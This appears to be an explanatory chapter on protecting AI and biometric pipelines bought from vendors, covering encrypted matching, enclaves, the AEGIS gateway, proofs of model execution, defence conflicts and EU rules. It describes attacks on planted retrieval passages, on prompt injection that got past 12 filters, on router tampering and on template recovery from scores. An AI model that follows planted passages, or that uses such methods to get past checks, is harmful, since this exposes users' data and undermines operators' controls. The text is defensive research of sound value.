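An integrator can send reference inputs to an encoder without anyone's permission, but stronger protections usually need the vendor's help. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences for language-model services and found that customers could deploy 20 of them on their own. Twelve of the 20 deal with the model's behaviour, for example by filtering out planted instructions. Five disguise or withhold sensitive parts of a prompt, two stop private examples in a prompt from leaking into answers, and one is the statistical test that compares an API with reference weights.

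The other 30 defences require the provider's involvement. They include every cryptographic and hardware mechanism in the sample, ten of which protect customers from the provider. A customer who distrusts a provider therefore depends on that provider to install the strongest protections. None of the 50 defences addresses supply-chain attackers or attacks that run up costs. Researchers had tested only 15 of the 50 on a live commercial service.

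| What the protection rests on | Example | Who must install it | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Matching on encrypted embeddings | Matching vendor and key holder | The key holder |
| Separation | Several companies compute on split data | All of those companies | That they do not pool their data |
| Hardware | Protected processor with attestation | Vendor or gateway; the customer runs the check | The chip maker and whoever inspected the code |
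| Checkable records | Proof that a certain model ran | Vendor; the customer or an auditor verifies | That the record refers to the right model |
| Identity | Signed files and a list of parts | Publisher signs, integrator checks | The publisher |
| Less data and access | Restricted keys, a local encoder | Integrator alone | The integrator's own systems |

### Matching on encrypted embeddings

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. From the encrypted forms of a and b, it can produce the encrypted forms of a + b and a × b. This is enough to compute a dot product:

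Enc(p · t) = Enc(p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … + p_d t_d)

In the face-login example, the matcher would receive encrypted versions of the new photo's embedding and the stored template. It would return an encrypted score of 0.9856, and the photo, template and score would all stay hidden from it.

If the matcher holds the decryption key, an intruder there can decrypt every template, so Rahimi and colleagues assume that the camera holds it. The first systems of this kind returned the encrypted score. Newer ones also compare the score with the threshold under encryption and return only an encrypted yes or no.

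In *CipherFace* (2025), one comparison of 128-entry templates took about 38 milliseconds, including 29 for the encrypted calculation. A million such calculations, run one after another, would take about eight hours. *IDFace* (2025) describes a method that searches a million encrypted templates in 126 milliseconds, about twice as long as an unprotected search. The method converts the templates into a form that takes less computation to compare, and it also wastes less space in each encrypted message. Many earlier methods were hundreds of times slower than an unprotected search.

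Encryption does not show that the matcher calculated correctly. *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (2026) leaves checking this to future work, which might use proofs of correct computation or several servers that repeat the calculation. In the paper's design, each user has a separate key and needs a secure backup of it. An integrator cannot add encrypted matching to Rekognition because AWS computes and compares the embeddings itself.

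### Splitting a calculation among companies

Multi-party computation splits data into shares instead of encrypting it with a secret key. To hide the number 0.48 from three companies, a user could give one company 5.10, another −3.20 and the third −1.42, which add up to 0.48. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that a share alone reveals nothing. To add two hidden numbers, each company adds its own shares of them. To multiply, the companies have to exchange messages, which is slower.

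The protection fails if enough of the companies pool their shares. Three vendors may therefore be less independent than they appear if they rent servers from the same cloud provider.

*Large-Scale MPC* (2024) describes a system for World ID, which scans people's irises to check that nobody registers twice. Three parties, each with eight Nvidia H100 processors, compared 4.29 billion pairs of iris codes per second. An iris code is a string of bits, so each comparison is simple.

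Language models need far more calculation. Zhou and colleagues cite PUMA, a three-party system from 2023 that needed about five minutes to generate each token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. Only two of the eight cryptographic systems in their survey ran a model that large. Cryptographic protection remains orders of magnitude slower than running a model without it.

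### Storing questions instead of documents

An integrator can protect a document search more cheaply by changing what it stores. In Shadow Queries, a method from Feng and colleagues, the vector store never receives the documents' own embeddings:

1. A language model writes ten short search queries that each document could answer.
2. The integrator embeds these queries and stores the ten vectors in shuffled order.
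3. A list links each vector to its document.
4. When a user's question is close to a stored query, the system returns the linked document.

With Shadow Queries, an attacker who inverts a stored vector gets an approximation of one query instead of the document. Feng and colleagues tested this with vec2text on ten collections of texts cut to 32 tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average word overlap between the recovered text and the document was 0.91 with no protection, 0.40 with noise on the embeddings, and 0.27 with Shadow Queries.

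They also tested an attacker who knows the method, takes a vector and its nine nearest neighbours, inverts all ten and asks a language model to reconstruct the document. The overlap rose to 0.34, which removes about half of the method's advantage over noise, and it exceeded the noise result on three of the ten collections. The comparison slightly favours noise because they did not adapt the attack to noise in the same way.

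Search quality mostly stayed close to that of an unprotected store. The largest loss was on a collection of arguments and counter-arguments, where the share of relevant documents in the top ten fell from 66% to 55%. The integrator has to store ten times as many vectors and run a language model once over every document.

The method hides a document's wording better than its topic. A thief with the same encoder can still search the stolen vectors for a topic such as "planned redundancies", because the stored queries are designed to match such searches. The integrator should also keep the list of links on its own machines, because a thief who has it knows which ten vectors belong together.

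### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer whose contents even the operating system cannot read or change. A customer cannot see inside it either, so the hardware has to provide evidence of which program is running there. This is the purpose of attestation:

1. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a short code derived from the exact program in the enclave.
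2. The customer sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
3. The hardware signs the measurement, the random number and the key for the enclave's encrypted connection.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is harmless. Someone still has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the expected measurement.

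Zhou and colleagues cite tests on Nvidia's Hopper processors, a 2022 design, in which protected mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%. The slowdown was close to zero with larger models and longer texts. But customers cannot turn this mode on or check it unless the provider allows it.

The enclave can also run on the customer's machine. In *MLCapsule*, Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018) put a vendor's encrypted model in an enclave there, so the customer's data stayed on that machine and the vendor could still charge per query. Their prototype used Intel's SGX, but they warned readers not to use the SGX generation of the time because a recent attack had broken it. Similar flaws remain a risk, and a customer cannot repair the chip.

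### AEGIS, a sealed gateway

Xie and colleagues used attestation to stop a gateway's operator from reading or changing requests. In their router, AEGIS, only the code that handles the text runs in an enclave. Accounts, billing and the choice of provider stay on the operator's ordinary computer.

The operator publishes the source code and signs the measurement, then records it in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. The customer rebuilds the program, checks that its measurement matches the logged one and saves the result. At the start of each session, a small program on the customer's machine checks the enclave's attestation and releases the prompt only if it passes. The enclave forwards the prompt unchanged to an address fixed in its code. The operator learns the token count but not the text.

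The tests covered four attacks: replacing a command in an answer, swapping a software package, making either change only under certain conditions, and searching prompts for secrets. All four worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. A recording of a live request on the operator's machine contained only encrypted text.

The trusted code has 851 lines, few enough for a customer to inspect. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in copies of it and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. With only ten planted faults, the test is weak evidence that either agent would catch a carefully hidden one.

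For a small request, AEGIS added 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay without an enclave. A 4-megabyte request took an extra 183 milliseconds. Opening a session added another 12 milliseconds.

Several risks remain. The operator still sees the size and timing of each encrypted piece of the answer, and other researchers reconstructed 29% of AI assistants' responses from this kind of information. The operator is better placed to do this than an outside eavesdropper because it can send known texts through its own accounts to train the attack. Its computer also holds the keys to the model providers, so a break-in could still expose those keys. The design also assumes the provider is honest.

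AEGIS works only if the operator installs it and the customer runs the check. A reseller that makes money from reading prompts has no reason to install it, so the design is more useful to an honest gateway operator that wants to prove it cannot read customers' prompts.

### Proofs and compact records

Sealing the gateway does not show which model the host ran, but a zero-knowledge proof can do so without revealing the weights. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights. It then computes a proof that a particular answer came from running those weights on a particular prompt, and the customer checks the proof. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports producing such proofs in under 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion parameters. That is too slow for every request in a chat, but a vendor could prove a random sample of answers afterward.

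TOPLOC, from 2025, is a lighter alternative. The host saves a compact record of the model's intermediate values as it runs. A verifier with the same weights can repeat the calculation and compare the results with the record. The check allows for normal rounding differences between machines but detects a changed model, prompt or numerical precision. For a closed model, the verifier would have to be an auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights.

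Neither record covers the hidden reasoning tokens that a provider bills for. CoIn, another system in the survey, checks how many there are and whether they are relevant to the answer, with a detection rate of up to 94.7%, but it cannot confirm that the promised model generated them. All three systems need the provider to take part.

### Signatures and inventories

Vendors also deliver files, such as software libraries and downloadable models. A digital signature on a file shows who published it and that nobody has changed it since. An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists a product's parts and their versions.

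A signature would not have stopped the tampered LiteLLM version 1.107.0, which came through the official channel. A fixed list of approved versions could have helped, because the tampered version was available for about two hours and an integrator that waited a few days before approving updates would have missed it. With an inventory, other integrators would have known which computers to check.

For a downloaded model, the inventory can include a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the file does. A matching hash shows that the encoder is still the one the integrator tested, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that was there from the start. For a hosted model, the integrator has no file to hash but can record the vendor, version name, region and the model's results on reference inputs.

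### If every vendor is secure, is the pipeline secure?

Suppose an integrator buys an encoder, a matcher and a template database from three vendors, and each passes a thorough audit. It is tempting to conclude that the whole pipeline is secure. The conclusion follows only with three further premises:

- All the guarantees cover the attacker in question.
- No sensitive data is exposed between the components.
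- Each component's output meets the assumptions behind the next one's guarantee.

Encrypted matching that returns precise scores can leak a template even when no vendor fails. The database holds only encrypted templates, and the matcher learns nothing from its calculation. But an attacker who controls the camera, and with it the decryption key, can submit chosen embeddings, read the scores and solve for the template. The matcher's guarantee covers only an intruder at the matcher, and the scores it returns to the camera contain the information that the encryption was meant to hide.

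Returning only decisions makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. Rahimi and colleagues argue that any template protection that keeps recognition accurate has this weakness. An accurate matcher has to accept embeddings near the template and reject the rest, so its decisions reveal the boundary between them. The pipeline also needs a limit on attempts, and auditing each component separately might not reveal that nobody is enforcing one.

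The last premise can fail too. A matcher that computes only a dot product may be correct for embeddings of length 1 and still admit a stranger who submits a longer vector. Zhou and colleagues cite another example from Debenedetti and colleagues. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can influence a model, but that guarantee can break down when other parts of the system, such as an output filter, reveal whether a record was in the training data. A model in protected hardware might still share a prompt cache among customers and leak their prompts through response times.

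The argument can succeed when someone states the premises and proves the connection. For AEGIS, Xie and colleagues proved a bound on the operator's advantage, meaning how much better than chance the operator can tell which of two prompts a customer sent:

Adv(prompt) ≤ Adv(enclave memory) + Adv(enclave execution) + Adv(attestation) + Adv(customer's connection) + Adv(provider's connection)

Each term on the right is an attacker's advantage against one part. If none exceeds one in a billion, the total is at most five in a billion. The result covers only one attacker, the operator, and only pairs of prompts that look the same in size, timing and billing. It also assumes that the relay code does what its inspectors believe.

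### Defences that weaken each other

Adding a defence can also weaken an existing one. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a framework that applies defences to a model in different combinations and orders. They surveyed 35 published defences, got 11 working in the framework and ran more than 700 combinations. They counted a pair as conflicting if accuracy or either defence's performance fell by more than a set threshold, starting at 2%.

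Of 15 pairs of defences that earlier researchers had also examined, eight conflicted. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial examples by including them in its training data, tended to suppress watermarks and conflicted with a method for removing backdoors after training. But combining it with the removal of unusual data before training made both defences work better than they did alone.

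The order in which defences were applied mattered in some combinations of three or more. Results were better when the developer removed unusual training images before adding a watermark. Removing them afterwards may have discarded some of the images that carried the watermark.

All the tests used one small image classifier and one dataset of small images, so eight in 15 is not an estimate for commercial services. Three results contradicted earlier findings, possibly because the studies used different versions of the techniques. Sharma and colleagues did not test defences installed by separate companies. But an encoder vendor could easily want both a watermark against copying and adversarial training against altered photos. The integrator would receive only the embeddings or scores, so it would have to test the finished pipeline to learn whether the two defences worked together.

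### What an integrator can do alone

For the face login, the integrator can put its own server between the camera and the recognition vendor. The server holds the vendor's key, requests the score, applies the threshold and sends the door only the decision to open or stay locked. A thief who takes the door's computer then gets neither the key nor any scores. The server should accept photos only from known cameras and should never accept embeddings.

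The server should also limit failed attempts. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the yes-or-no attack on a template with 512 entries takes about 10,000 + 20 × 512 = 20,240 attempts, of which about 15,000 would fail. With a limit of ten failures a day on a named account, the attack would take around four years. A building entrance has no named account, so the server has to count failures by door and look for the same face returning.

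Searching and enrolling need separate keys. The server at the entrance only needs to search the collection, so its key should not permit adding faces. The enrolment desk can hold the other key, with a second employee approving each new face. A search-only key still gives access to scores, and about 100 scores were enough to impersonate most people on Rekognition, so the integrator should restrict where the key works and keep scores out of ordinary logs.

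For the document search, only the program that builds the index should be able to write to the vector store. The program that answers questions needs a read-only key. If the indexing program computes every vector from the document text and refuses ready-made vectors, an attacker cannot use it to plant vectors of their own design, but someone who can edit a document can still plant a misleading passage.

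Zhou and colleagues describe two protections against such passages that work with an unmodified commercial API. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so that a limited number of bad passages provably cannot change the result. In CaMeL, one model plans the task from the user's question alone, while another reads the documents but cannot choose which tools to use. CaMeL therefore cannot do tasks in which a document has to determine the next step. Filters that use a model to detect malicious text are easier to add but have performed poorly. In one study that Zhou and colleagues cite, attackers who adapted their methods got past all 12 defences they tried, most of them more than 90% of the time.

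An integrator can also replace names and account numbers in a prompt with placeholders and restore them in the answer. The placeholders hide identities better than they hide the prompt's meaning, since a vendor that sees a question about Employee A's redundancy can still infer that the company is planning redundancies.

Both products need pinned component versions and tests of the whole chain. The integrator should record which encoder version each threshold belongs to, and measure the error rates again before changing the encoder or the threshold. For the face login, testers should hold photos and screens up to the real camera. For the document search, they should plant a harmless false passage and check whether it reaches the final answer. Testing components separately can badly understate the risk, as it did with the cheque reader.

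### Legal duties and standards

The EU's AI Act places most of its security duties on high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. Article 15, as Zhou and colleagues summarise it, requires high-risk systems to resist poisoned data and models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 55 requires adversarial testing and cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

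Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the legal duties of its provider. The provider and its component suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement unless they supply a general-purpose model. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules, so an integrator should check when each duty takes effect.

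These rules may not apply to either example. The Act treats remote biometric identification as high-risk but excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, and its recitals extend this exclusion to checks for access to a service or a building. A document search is unlikely to be high-risk unless the company uses it for a purpose on the Act's list, such as selecting job applicants. If the high-risk rules do not apply, the integrator has to negotiate for the same information.

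Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have more specific duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. A firm remains fully responsible for what it outsources and must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. The contracts must state where the supplier processes data and require the supplier to help after an incident. For critical or important functions, the firm also needs audit rights, an exit plan and terms on subcontracting. A bank that bought such a function through a chain of anonymous resellers would struggle to meet these requirements.

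For face templates, the main international standard is ISO/IEC 24745. Rahimi and colleagues list its three requirements:

- **Irreversibility:** nobody can feasibly recover the original template from the protected one.
- **Unlinkability:** nobody can match a person's protected templates across different systems.
- **Renewability:** the operator can replace a stolen protected template with a new one made from the same face.

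The attacks through scores and decisions defeat the irreversibility of encrypted matching without touching the stored data, so encrypted matching seems to meet all three requirements only if one looks at the stored data alone. Renewing the template afterwards does not help, because an attacker who has recovered the original can use it against the replacement. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

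The largest gap concerns service integrity. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of laws and standards, including the AI Act, NIST's AI risk framework and Chinese rules on generative AI. None requires vendors to let customers verify which model processed a request or how many tokens it used. An integrator that wants this right has to put it in the contract.
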